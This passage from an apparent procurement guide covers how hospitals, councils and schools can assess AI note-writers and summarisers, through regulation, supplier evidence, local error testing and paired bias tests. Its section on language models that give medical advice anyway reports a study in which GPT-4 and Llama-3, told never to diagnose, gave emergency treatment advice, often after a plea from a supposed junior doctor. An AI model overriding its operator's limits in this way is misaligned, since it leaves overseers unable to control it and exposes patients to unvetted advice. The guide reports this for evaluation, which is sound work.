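- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

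The FDA mentions patient summaries and discharge papers among the outputs that can meet the third condition, so the hospital's note-writer would probably not count as a device in the United States.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. A product may therefore legally be a device even if its supplier says "the FDA doesn't regulate this". Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so the company will usually make that judgement too.

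The FDA's leniency can cover software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. It can also cover software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, but software that reads the scan itself remains a device under full oversight. The FDA is strict about urgent decisions because people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, especially when they have no time to think. So note-writing software that suggests diagnoses could fall outside the device rules in a routine clinic but under them in an emergency department, if the company markets it for both.

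Countries can therefore regulate the same clinical software quite differently. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a 2024 paper, notes that software which suggests diagnoses or treatments to doctors is classed as at least moderate risk in the EU, but may not count as a medical device in the United States. A British or European hospital should give little weight to an American supplier's statement that its product is "not a device".

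A 2024 US federal rule made developers of certified health-record software tell customers how they had developed and tested the predictive AI supplied with it. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing most of these disclosure requirements. An American hospital should check whether the requirements still apply and save a copy of any disclosures it can already see.

### Language models that give medical advice anyway

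A supplier may say that it has instructed its model not to give diagnoses. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether such instructions work. They told two models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, that they were decision-support tools without FDA authorisation. For that reason, the models were to support the professional's judgement and never give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

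The researchers then asked for advice in five medical fields. Each conversation began with a question about preventive care, moved on to an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or a stroke, and ended with a plea from a user who claimed to be an inexperienced junior doctor. The researchers ran each conversation five times, which gave 25 answers per model at each stage. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

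| Answers that broke the instructions | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from a "junior doctor" | 80% | 36% |
| The same plea, with 48 examples in the instructions | 68% | 76% |

The added examples made no difference to the overall results for emergencies. After the plea, they seem to have helped a little with GPT-4 and made Llama-3 much worse, though with 25 answers per figure the smaller differences may be chance. The zeros for preventive care don't count four answers in which Llama-3 began to give forbidden advice, then replaced the text with an apology. In a hospital, a doctor might have read the advice before it was replaced.

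Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples of Llama-3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose.

The experiment doesn't show that the two models were legally medical devices, since their makers didn't intend them for this use. It also tested chatbots, and finished clinical products may have better safeguards than a written instruction. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may obey such instructions more reliably. Still, a hospital shouldn't accept an instruction as proof of how any model will behave. It can test note-writing software by giving it a staged emergency and asking for a diagnosis. The FDA's looser new policy wouldn't change the result for emergencies, which the policy still excludes.

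### Light rules or strict ones

The main argument for light rules is that strict ones keep useful software away from doctors and patients. NHS England expects note-writing software to cut paperwork and free time for more appointments. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics of the US FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chair of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with little basis in the law and held back innovation. The FDA's commissioner said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the agency, unusually, made these fairly large changes without asking for public comment.

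Requiring Class I status for British summarisers also gave small companies paperwork without showing that anyone had tested the product, because the class never involved an outside assessment. The duties to monitor and report incidents were probably more useful than the class itself.

Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes that regulators concentrate their monitoring on AI devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause real harm. This seems sensible, but it covers only products that are already devices. A generative summariser is unpredictable and can leave out a patient's allergy, yet it would escape this monitoring because it isn't a device.

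Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. They say the FDA should intervene. Their argument is stronger for chatbots than for note-writing software, because the FDA treats software that makes medical recommendations to patients as a device, and patients have no training to check the answers.

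Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could authorise language models for general decision support rather than one use at a time. They admit that nobody knows how best to test the safety of a model with so many uses.

There is little evidence on how much harm AI note-writers do. On 6 August 2026, a week after MHRA's guidance, England's health safety investigators announced an inquiry into their use in hospitals, because the risks to patients are not fully understood. Mills & Reeve expect the inquiry to cover products that aren't medical devices. The inquiry's report is due in summer 2027, and many hospitals will have signed contracts by then. Until there is better evidence, light rules for plain summarisers seem defensible if hospitals do the checking that regulators have left to them.

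### Questions for the supplier

The hospital should put these questions in writing and ask for answers about the version it would use. Several come from NHS England's list for buyers.

| Question | Answers that should raise the rating |
|---|---|
| Is the product a medical device in this country, in which class, and under which rule? | The supplier can't name the rule, cites another country's rules or relies on a disclaimer |
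| If it is in class IIa or higher, which outside body assessed it, and does the certificate cover this version? | The supplier offers only a registration number |
| Does any feature suggest diagnoses, treatments or next steps, including features that are switched off? | Yes, although the supplier calls the product administrative or puts it in class I |
| Can a user get a diagnosis by typing a request? | Yes, or only a warning or an instruction to the model prevents it |
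| Do suggested codes come only from conditions that somebody named? | The product infers them |
| Can it save a note or place an order before a clinician approves it? | Yes |
| Has its device status changed since 2025, and why? | The supplier dropped the status but kept the medical claims or features |
| Who monitors errors and reports serious incidents? | Nobody, or only the hospital |

If the product suggests diagnoses or acts without approval and no outside body has assessed it for that, the hospital should rate it high-risk until the supplier removes the feature or gets the assessment. Switching the feature off isn't enough if the supplier can turn it back on in the next update.

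## What evidence to demand and what it proves

A buyer that doubts a low-risk label can ask the provider for evidence, but may receive 200 pages of certificates, policies and test scores that don't show how often the product makes serious mistakes. The most useful evidence shows how the current version of the product performs on work like the buyer's, and is hard for the provider to manipulate.

### Ten kinds of evidence, ranked

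The ranking below follows those criteria. It is a judgement and isn't based on any study.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show | How a provider can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product's test results, with raw data | How often it made each kind of mistake | How it will do on the buyer's cases | Choosing easy cases or reporting the best of several runs |
| 2 | Incident and complaint logs | What has gone wrong in real use | Mistakes nobody noticed | Defining "incident" narrowly |
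| 3 | Independent audit | Whether an outsider could confirm certain claims | Anything outside the agreed scope | Leaving accuracy out of the scope |
| 4 | Reports from other customers | How staff really use the product | How often it fails unnoticed | Picking the customers |
| 5 | Clinical safety file | Which dangers the provider considered | Whether the safeguards work | Relying on "staff will check" for every danger |
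| 6 | Written classification assessment | The provider's legal reasoning | Whether the product is accurate | Describing the purpose too narrowly |
| 7 | Data protection assessment | Where personal data goes and who can see it | Whether the output is right | Sending every customer the same template |
| 8 | Names and versions of the underlying models | Which published warnings apply | How the product performs | Naming a model family without the version |
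| 9 | The model maker's system card | Known weaknesses of the model | The effect of anything the product company added | Quoting the model's scores as the product's |
| 10 | EU database entry | Which exemption the provider claims | Why it thinks the exemption applies | Presenting the entry as an approval |

Buyers don't have to ask for these in order of rank. Model names and versions prove little by themselves, but a provider can supply them in a minute and the buyer needs them to interpret most of the rest.

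A maker's admission of a weakness deserves more weight than its praise for its own product, even when the admission appears in a low-ranked kind of document. OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in high-risk settings appeared in such a document, but it was among the most useful things a hospital choosing a note-writing tool could have read.

### Test results and the data behind them

A figure such as "96% accurate" means little without the test cases behind it. The buyer should ask for a file with one row per case, showing the input, the output and how the output was scored. The buyer also needs to know who chose the cases, what counted as a mistake and which version of the product the provider tested.

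Suppose the provider of the case-note summariser tested it on 500 files and found a serious omission in 20 summaries, or 4%. The raw data might show that 15 of those 20 came from the 60 files longer than 200 pages. The error rate would then be 25% for long files and about 1% for the others. A council where 70% of the files are long should expect a rate of about 18%, which it could calculate only with the raw data.

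Small tests also prove less than they seem to. If a provider found no serious omissions in 200 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases. At that rate, a council that produces 4,000 summaries a year would have about 60 with a serious omission.

A provider can get a flattering result without lying. It may leave out badly scanned notes because it considers them an unfair test, or keep adjusting the product and retesting it on the same cases, then report the last round. It may also use a second language model to score the results, which is cheap, but both models may miss the same things. A council can check for this by rescoring 50 cases itself, mainly ones that the provider counted as correct. Even if the results are good, they come from somebody else's files, so the council will still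 need a trial on its own files.

### Logs, audits and other customers

An incident log is only useful alongside a count of how often customers used the product. Twelve serious complaints would be alarming after 3,000 summaries and reassuring after 3 million, if people reported most of the mistakes. They usually don't report them, and users of New York's chatbot rated only about one answer in 30. So an empty log for a widely used product is more likely to mean that nobody collects complaints, or that the company files them under "user error". The buyer should ask for support tickets as well as whatever the provider calls incidents.

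The provider of a product labelled low-risk may have no incident log, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, according to the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

An independent audit could be the best evidence on the list or nearly worthless, depending on its scope. Suppliers may offer an information security certificate, which covers protecting data from intruders but does not show whether a summary leaves out an injury. The buyer should ask for the full report and check who paid for it, which version the auditor examined, and whether the auditor ran the product or only read documents about it.

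Buyers should find other customers themselves, because the provider will suggest satisfied ones. A council that dropped the product after a pilot can probably teach a buyer more than one that renewed its contract. It also helps to ask each customer how they would know if the product had left something out, because their satisfaction is weak evidence if they wouldn't know.

A hospital can also ask for the clinical safety file, which lists the ways a product could hurt a patient and the safeguard against each. The file covers only dangers somebody thought of. If the safeguard is nearly always "the doctor reviews the note", the product's safety depends mostly on busy doctors reading carefully.

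The deployer is partly responsible for the data protection assessment, and the provider's version is at best a first draft. From December 2027, under the amended Article 27, a public body that must assess a product's effects on fundamental rights can refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work but also carries over any gaps. For example, an assessment written about data storage may not cover wrong summaries.

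### Tests of the model are not tests of the product

Model makers often publish a system card, a document with a model's test results and known weaknesses. Product companies like to quote these results because the model maker has already done the testing and the scores tend to be good. But the model maker hasn't tested anything the product company added.

The case-note summariser shows how a product can do much worse than the model it runs on. A long file may not fit into the model at once, so the product might first pick out the relevant notes, then summarise them in batches, then merge the batches into one page. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each step keeps an important fact 98% of the time and that losses are independent. The fact then survives all three steps 94% of the time. If a family's file contains five such facts, about 26% of the summaries will lack at least one of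 them, compared with 10% if there were only one step.

A product can also do better than its model, for example if the company has added a check that compares every summary with the original notes. The system card can't show this either. The card is most useful to a buyer for the weaknesses it lists and the uses the model maker advises against, because a product company that has dealt with these should be able to explain how.

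The card is also useful only for the exact version of the model it describes. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the Act, changes to an AI system have, in principle, no legal consequences unless the system is high-risk. The provider of a low-risk product can therefore usually switch to another model without the Act requiring it to retest the product.

### What EU law gives the buyer of a low-risk product

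EU law gives the buyer very little evidence, and how much depends on why the provider considers the product low-risk. If the provider accepts that the product is on the Annex III list but claims an exemption, Article 6(4) requires it to write an assessment and register the product. If it claims that the product was never on the list, it has to do neither. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer the second claim, even though it is bolder.

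The European Commission sets out in its draft guidelines what the written assessment should contain:

- the product's intended purpose
- why the product is on the list
- which condition for exemption applies, and why
- why the product doesn't profile anyone

Only regulators have a right to see it. The Commission merely encourages buyers to check the EU database for products that use the exemption.

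Buyers should ask for the assessment anyway. Article 6(4) doesn't stop a provider from sharing it, and sending an existing document takes almost no effort. The duty to write one starts only in December 2027, so until then a provider may truthfully reply that it doesn't have one. It could still answer the four points on a single page. A provider that thinks its product isn't on the list could do the same, giving its reason for that view instead of the exemption. For the summariser, the answer on profiling will probably be the most revealing, because the council can compare it with the evaluative sentences in sample summaries.

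If the provider refuses, a regulator may still get the document. The regulator is usually a national authority, but for most products built on the provider's own foundation model it will be the Commission's AI Office. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. A council could take its concern to such a body, but the body would not have to share the document with the council.

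### The shorter database entry

The 2026 amendment removed the most useful part of the database entry, the provider's short summary of why it considers the product not high-risk. That summary was point 7 of the original nine in Section B of Annex VIII, which lists what a provider must enter for an exempt product. The European Union's *Annex VIII* page marks point 7 as deleted, along with point 9, the list of EU countries where the product is available.

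The entry still contains the provider's contact details, the product's name, its intended purpose, the exemption condition the provider relies on (point 6) and whether the product is still on the market. A council might learn that a summariser's maker claims the "preparatory task" condition, but not why the maker thinks a summary is only preparation. Without point 9, the council will also have more trouble finding customers in other countries to ask about their experience.

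The European Commission originally planned to drop these entries altogether. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, and the Commission publicly described it as "reducing the registration burden". The European Parliament and the Council thought a shorter form would save providers money without weakening protection.

One of their reasons for deleting the summary was that exempt products don't pose a significant risk. This is a weak argument, because a reader would consult the entry to find out whether the product deserves its exemption. A short summary would also have added little work for a provider that already has to write a full assessment. A few sentences by the provider would have been a poor check on the label, but they would have given a buyer something specific to question.

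The EU database of high-risk AI systems doesn't yet seem to be in real use. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page calls it the official database, but the site is labelled "POC", for proof of concept. Its *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 systems. One comes from a provider called "High Risk Test CY" and has "TESTING DATA" as its input, and a crop-monitoring system appears under essential services. A buyer therefore can't learn anything about a product from whether it is listed there.

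The date when registration becomes compulsory is also slightly unclear. Article 49(2), quoted in the European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), requires providers to register an exempt product before they put it on the market. The amendment did not postpone that part of the Act, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers products exempt under Article 6(3), which doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. According to a Council of the EU working paper on the proposed delay, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. On that reading, there is nothing to be exempt from before then, so registration in practice becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027.

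A missing entry will be hard to interpret even after that. The provider may think the product isn't on the list, may have ignored the duty, or may have put the product on sale before December 2027. The text doesn't make clear whether a product put on sale before then ever needs an entry. The buyer can ask which explanation applies.

High-risk products will come with more public evidence. Public bodies have to register their use of these products and include summaries of their fundamental rights assessments and, where applicable, their data protection assessments. A council considering a high-risk product could therefore read what other councils had concluded about it. A product exempted as low-risk will have no such entries.

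### How a disclaimer cuts off evidence

The Act's strongest right to evidence belongs to an organisation that turns someone else's product into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. If the school started grading with the essay-feedback assistant, it could be in that position. Under the amended Article 25(2), the assistant's original maker would have to give the school three things where relevant:

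- technical documents detailed enough to assess whether the product meets the high-risk requirements
- the product's known limitations and failure modes, meaning the typical ways in which it goes wrong
- targeted access for testing

The amendment also lets regulators fine a company that breaches this duty. The school would get much of what a careful buyer would have wanted before buying.

None of this applies if the maker "has clearly specified" that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. The school would then have a provider's legal duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them, and would probably have to stop using the assistant for grades.

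The exception has a fair purpose, because a small company that built a tool for commenting on drafts shouldn't have to help every customer who uses it for something else. But the clause is easy to write and removes a duty that carries fines, so most providers of low-risk products will probably include one. The same clause can help keep the product out of the high-risk class and let the provider withhold its list of known failures.

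The clause doesn't protect a provider whose own brochure promotes grading. It's also unsettled how clear the wording has to be, and a vague line about "appropriate use" may not be enough.

A deployer that only re-rates a product doesn't become its provider, so Article 25(2) doesn't entitle it to any documents, with or without the clause. The duty also doesn't start until December 2027 for Annex III uses. A buyer should therefore ask for the three items before it signs, while the provider still wants the sale, and require continued disclosure in the contract.

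### When the provider refuses

Providers sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request for evidence. The buyer's best response is to offer a way to check the evidence that avoids the stated problem, and see whether the provider accepts.

**"That is a trade secret."** A company's source code and the instructions it has written for its model can be trade secrets. The claim is less convincing for test results, such as the number of summaries that left out an injury. The buyer can offer to inspect the documents under a confidentiality agreement, for example by sending two people to read them at the provider's office and take notes on agreed points. A public body should first check that its freedom of information law lets it keep such a promise. If the provider won't let anyone from the buyer's side see test results on any terms, the buyer should raise the rating.

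**"That would create a security risk."** A provider has good reason to withhold instructions for getting past its safeguards, but an error rate doesn't help an attacker. As a compromise, an outside tester whom both sides accept can get access to the product and report the results without the sensitive details. If the provider accepts only a tester it chose, or none at all, the buyer should raise the risk rating.

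**"Our model supplier will not tell us."** This may be true, since a small company has little power over a large model maker. The provider can still write a summary of what it knows, including the model's name, the dates of changes and its own test results. The buyer should then check the summary against a random sample of the provider's records. If the provider had wrongly scored 5% of its test cases as correct, a random sample of 60 cases would contain at least one of these errors about 95% of the time.

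For a high-risk product, this third excuse wouldn't be enough. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A company that can't find out which version of a model it uses could therefore not meet the high-risk duties if its label turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to raise the rating.

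An example shows why the compromise matters. Suppose that 21% of low-risk labels are wrong, as estimated earlier, and that the first request is refused by 60% of providers with a wrong label and 30% of those with a right one. A refusal then raises the chance of a wrong label only from 21% to 35%, because many honest companies are secretive too. Now suppose that 40% of all providers with a wrong label refuse both the first request and the compromise, but only 5% of all those with a right label do. After both refusals, the chance of a wrong label is 68%. No study has measured these rates, but a provider with good results has much less reason to refuse a confidential inspection than to refuse to publish its files.

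If a maker refuses to provide evidence, the buyer gives 3 points to whichever of the four factors that evidence would have informed. For example, if the maker of the essay-feedback assistant won't reveal how often its comments are wrong, the school can't tell how many mistakes teachers would catch, so it raises the score for noticing from 2 to 3. That raises the total from 7 to 8 and the rating from low to medium.

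A provider that says it has never tested something should get the same score as one that refuses to answer, because the buyer lacks evidence either way. But the first answer is honest, and small companies will often have to give it. A provider that gives it may also be glad to help with a test.

### A request list for the council

The council can send this list to the summariser's provider before it starts a trial. It should ask for a named person to give dated answers about the version on sale.

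| Request | What to accept instead |
|---|---|
| The name and version of every AI model in the product, and the date of each change in the past year | The dates of the changes, with product tests done after the latest one |
| One page on whether the product is on the Annex III list, which exemption applies if it is, and why the product doesn't profile anyone | Nothing, because a provider that has chosen a label can explain it |
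| The terms of use, user guide and sales material, with every forbidden use marked | The unmarked documents |
| Test results with one row per case, counting omissions and invented statements separately | 60 test records that the council picks at random and reads in confidence |
| Separate results for long files, scanned notes and notes full of abbreviations | A statement that no such test exists |
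| Known failure modes, and what the company has done about each | A report by a tester whom both sides accept |
| All complaints and incidents from the past 12 months, with the number of summaries produced | Totals by type, and 30 support tickets that the council picks, with names removed |
| Where the company stores case notes, who can read them and whether anyone trains models on them | Nothing, because the council needs this for its own data protection assessment |
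| The full report of any outside audit | The pages on scope and failed checks |
| Every council that has used the product, including those that stopped | A written promise that customers may speak freely to the council |

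## Testing the product on local cases

Even good evidence from a provider comes from other organisations' cases, so the council has to run the summariser on a sample of its own files and count the serious mistakes. Many organisations skip local testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper, reports that of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias, even though an outside test had found Epic's sepsis model far less accurate than advertised.

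### Defining a harmful error

The council should write down what counts as a harmful error before anyone reads a summary. It might define one as "any missing or false statement that could change a decision about someone's safety, health or care". A missing injury would count, but a misspelt street name wouldn't. A page of borderline examples helps more than a longer definition.

Without written rules, graders disagree a lot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade how much each fact from a medical consultation mattered. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 between two models relying on their own judgement and 0.66 between two models using a written guide. The pairs of models and the sets of facts differed, so the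 guide may not explain the whole difference. But a clinician from outside the study who used the guide gave the same grade as the researchers on 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three.

The council should also count the summaries that contain at least one harmful error, rather than the sentences with errors, because social workers read whole summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a large study of AI-written clinical notes that found invented content in 1.47% of sentences, fewer than half of them serious. If each note has 30 sentences and the errors are independent, about 36% of notes contain at least one invention, and a provider could honestly quote either figure.

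### Choosing the cases

The council should draw the files at random from the full list, because staff asked for examples tend to remember the unusual ones or offer the tidy ones. A random sample may contain few difficult files, such as very long ones or those with scanned notes, so the council should draw extra files of that kind and give them less weight in the overall results.

Suppose difficult files make up 20% of the council's files but half of a sample of 300. The product makes a harmful error in 6 of the 150 difficult files (4%) and in 1 of the 150 others (0.7%). The raw error rate, 7 out of 300 or 2.3%, overstates the rate in normal use. Weighting each group by its true share gives 20% of 4% plus 80% of 0.7%, or about 1.3%. The council should also consider the 4% rate, since the families with the longest files often have the most at stake.

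Staged cases can fill gaps in the real ones. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a 2026 study, ran simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors through two AI note-writers. One carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. When the interpreter got the patient's words wrong, one product repeated 8 errors out of 10 and the other repeated all 10. A human note-taker who didn't speak the patient's language might have done no better. Still, a hospital where a third of consultations involve an interpreter needs to know about these errors, and it wouldn't find them by testing only on English-speaking patients.

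### Running the product without affecting anyone

Medical researchers call it a "silent trial" when an AI system runs on live cases but the staff handling them never see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Toronto, of a model that predicted from ultrasound images which children's kidneys would need surgery. The model's score was how often it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.90 on the original data, but on new patients it flagged every kidney and so scored 0.50.

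The main cause was that the hospital's new images were in a different file format. After the researchers converted them, the score rose to 0.85. No doctor had seen the predictions, so the failure hurt nobody.

That model was much simpler than the products on sale now, but a summariser could fail in a similar way if the council's case-management system cut off long notes before passing them on. The council should therefore test the product through that system rather than pasting text into a demonstration version.

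A silent trial of the summariser is fairly easy to arrange. Social workers go on reading the original notes, while a separate team produces and scores summaries that never enter the files. In a trial of the note-writer, the doctor writes the usual note and the hospital keeps the recording until scoring is over. Both trials need one exception to the silence. The scorers have to tell the staff on a case about any danger the staff seem to have missed.

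Predictions take longer to test because someone has to wait for the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long patients will stay. The trial covered 1,052 admissions. A council testing summaries of existing files could finish in weeks, but it will have to write its own plan. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announced a review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and wide differences in how researchers ran them.

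### Scoring the summaries

Two people should score every summary separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They should also score some summaries written by staff, presented in the same layout, without knowing which are which. This shows whether the product is worse than current practice. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had each written notes by hand for the six patients affected, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft, which suggests that most of the AI's omissions weren't critical.

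However, a summary written by staff is not a reliable standard to score the product against. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Scorers should therefore list the important facts from the original file before they read the product's summary, then check that each one appears, because omissions are easy to miss when reading the summary alone.

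At 20 minutes per scoring, scoring 300 summaries twice takes 200 hours. If the council uses a language model as the scorer to save time, it may miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using a model as a judge on pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single error. The AI judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two apart when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Making the model list the facts first helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

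A test in another field supports this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. An AI scorer may therefore save time in finding invented statements, but people have to look for omissions.

### What a clean result proves

The council should set a pass mark before the scorers start. For example, if the pass mark is no harmful errors in 300 summaries and the scorers find none, the summariser passes.

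The 95% upper limit used earlier, three divided by the number of cases, comes from the chance of seeing no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If a test of 300 summaries finds no errors, the limit is 1%, so a large council that produces 40,000 summaries a year could still have up to 400 with a harmful error, though the true number may be much lower.

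The calculation also assumes that the scorers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report none. The council can measure how many errors its scorers catch by adding 20 summaries with planted errors to the ones they check. If they find 12 of the 20, or 60%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7% (1% divided by 0.6), or roughly 670 summaries a year. The 60% is a rough estimate, since with only 20 planted errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

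If the scorers do find errors, the limits rise quickly:

| Harmful errors found in 300 summaries | Upper limit on the true rate | Upper limit per 40,000 summaries | Upper limit on the rate if scorers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 400 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 630 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1,030 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,400 | 5.8% |

A test that allows no harmful errors can fail a good product. A product that makes one in every 500 summaries would fail the 300-summary test 45% of the time. If the council scored 630 summaries and allowed two errors, the same product would pass about 87% of the time, and a pass would still put the rate below 1%. This would take about twice as much scoring. The council must not decide that two errors are acceptable after finding two in 300.

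A local test can't confirm a very low error rate, such as the one in 100,000 that Pieces advertised, but it can quickly reveal frequent errors. *One note in three* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, tested three commercial AI note-writers on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31% of the 565 notes. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Not every failure was dangerous, and the lead researcher's company, Composo, runs automated checks of AI notes, so it benefits from concern about them. But if a product fails in anywhere near 31% of notes, checking 20 will almost certainly reveal at least one failure.

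The council can therefore begin with 30 summaries, which take about 20 hours to score twice. If it finds several harmful errors, it can stop there. If it finds none, the rate of harmful errors is probably below 10%, and the other 270 summaries are worth scoring. The plan should set out both stages in advance.

### Why 300 summaries may count as 77

The rule of three works only if each summary provides independent evidence. Suppose one social worker always writes "NAI" for "non-accidental injury" and the product handles this correctly. Testing it on thirty of her files will repeat the same good result, but won't show whether it can handle a colleague's "?bruise, see prev". Files about the same family, or from the same team with the same template, have the same problem.

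Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of files per worker and r is how similar one worker's files are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose r is 0.1, which is a guess. If the 300 files come from 10 workers with 30 files each, the design effect is 3.9. The sample is equivalent to about 77 independent files, and a clean result puts the limit at 3.9%. With 100 workers and three files each, the design effect is 1.2, the sample is equivalent to 250 independent files, and the limit is 1.2%. The scoring takes as long either way, so the council should spread the sample over as many workers as it can.

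The same caution applies when reading other people's trials. The first silent trial in Toronto covered 523 kidney scans, but they came from only 150 children.

A clean result for the whole sample is also weaker evidence about any group within it. If 60 of the 300 files concern families who needed an interpreter, the limit for those families is 3 divided by 60, or 5%.

### Paired tests for bias

A product can pass an accuracy test and still describe some people's needs less fully than others'. A council can check for this with a paired test, in which it makes two versions of each file that differ only in a name or a gender, runs both through the product and compares the summaries. Simply comparing the summaries of men's and women's original files can't show whether the product treats them differently, because the men and women in those files have different problems.

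Suppose the council does this with 500 care records, each with one version about "Mrs Smith" and another about "Mr Smith". It replaces the names and pronouns in the summaries with neutral ones, so the scorers can't tell which is which, and asks them whether each summary plays down the person's needs. In 470 pairs, both versions get the same answer. In 22 pairs only the woman's version plays down her needs, and in 8 only the man's does.

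McNemar's test leaves out the 470 matching pairs and measures how far the other 30 depart from an even split. The formula is the difference between the two counts squared, divided by their total: (22 − 8)² ÷ (22 + 8) = 196 ÷ 30, or about 6.5. If the product treated both versions alike, a value this large would come up only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). Language models often give slightly different answers to the same text, but these random differences should fall about equally in both directions.

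The gap is 14 pairs in 500, or 2.8 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that the bias is large. If half of the council's 40,000 summaries a year are about women, the product would play down the needs of about 560 more people a year than if those women had been men. The council should also decide beforehand which characteristics to test. If it tests five and counts any p below 0.05 as bias, an unbiased product has about a 23% chance of failing at least one test.

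### Gender in English care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes a paired test on documents very similar to the council's. It used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Meta's Llama 3 produced a gender-swapped version of each description, and a program removed pairs whose sentences no longer matched. Four models (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019) then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

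Gemma described men and women differently. It used about 5% more words about physical health for men, and it used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. It said one man was treated in hospital for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but when the same record had a woman's name, it wrote "health complications". Invented diagnoses were very rare, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's health problems or describing them vaguely. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, while BART and T5 showed some differences.

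Llama 3 had also tidied and rewritten the texts that all four models summarised, which might have helped it a little. The study didn't test whether the wording changed anyone's care, but Rickman argues that it could, because managers use such records to judge how urgent a case is.

These models are now outdated, and the results don't show how the model in a product sold in 2026 behaves. But the study still shows that models of the same generation can differ sharply, so a council can't assume that a recent model is fair. The measuring tool also needs testing. Rickman dropped one program for rating the tone of a text because it gave different scores to records that were identical except for gender. The code is public, so a council with some technical help could repeat the study on the product it wants to buy.

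### Names in behaviour plans

For schools, the closest example is an assessment of four AI teacher assistants by Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. It rated the category "Moderate Risk". It also tested whether a pupil's name affected the advice from two of the products, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the testers submitted the same request, about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 with names typical of Black Americans.

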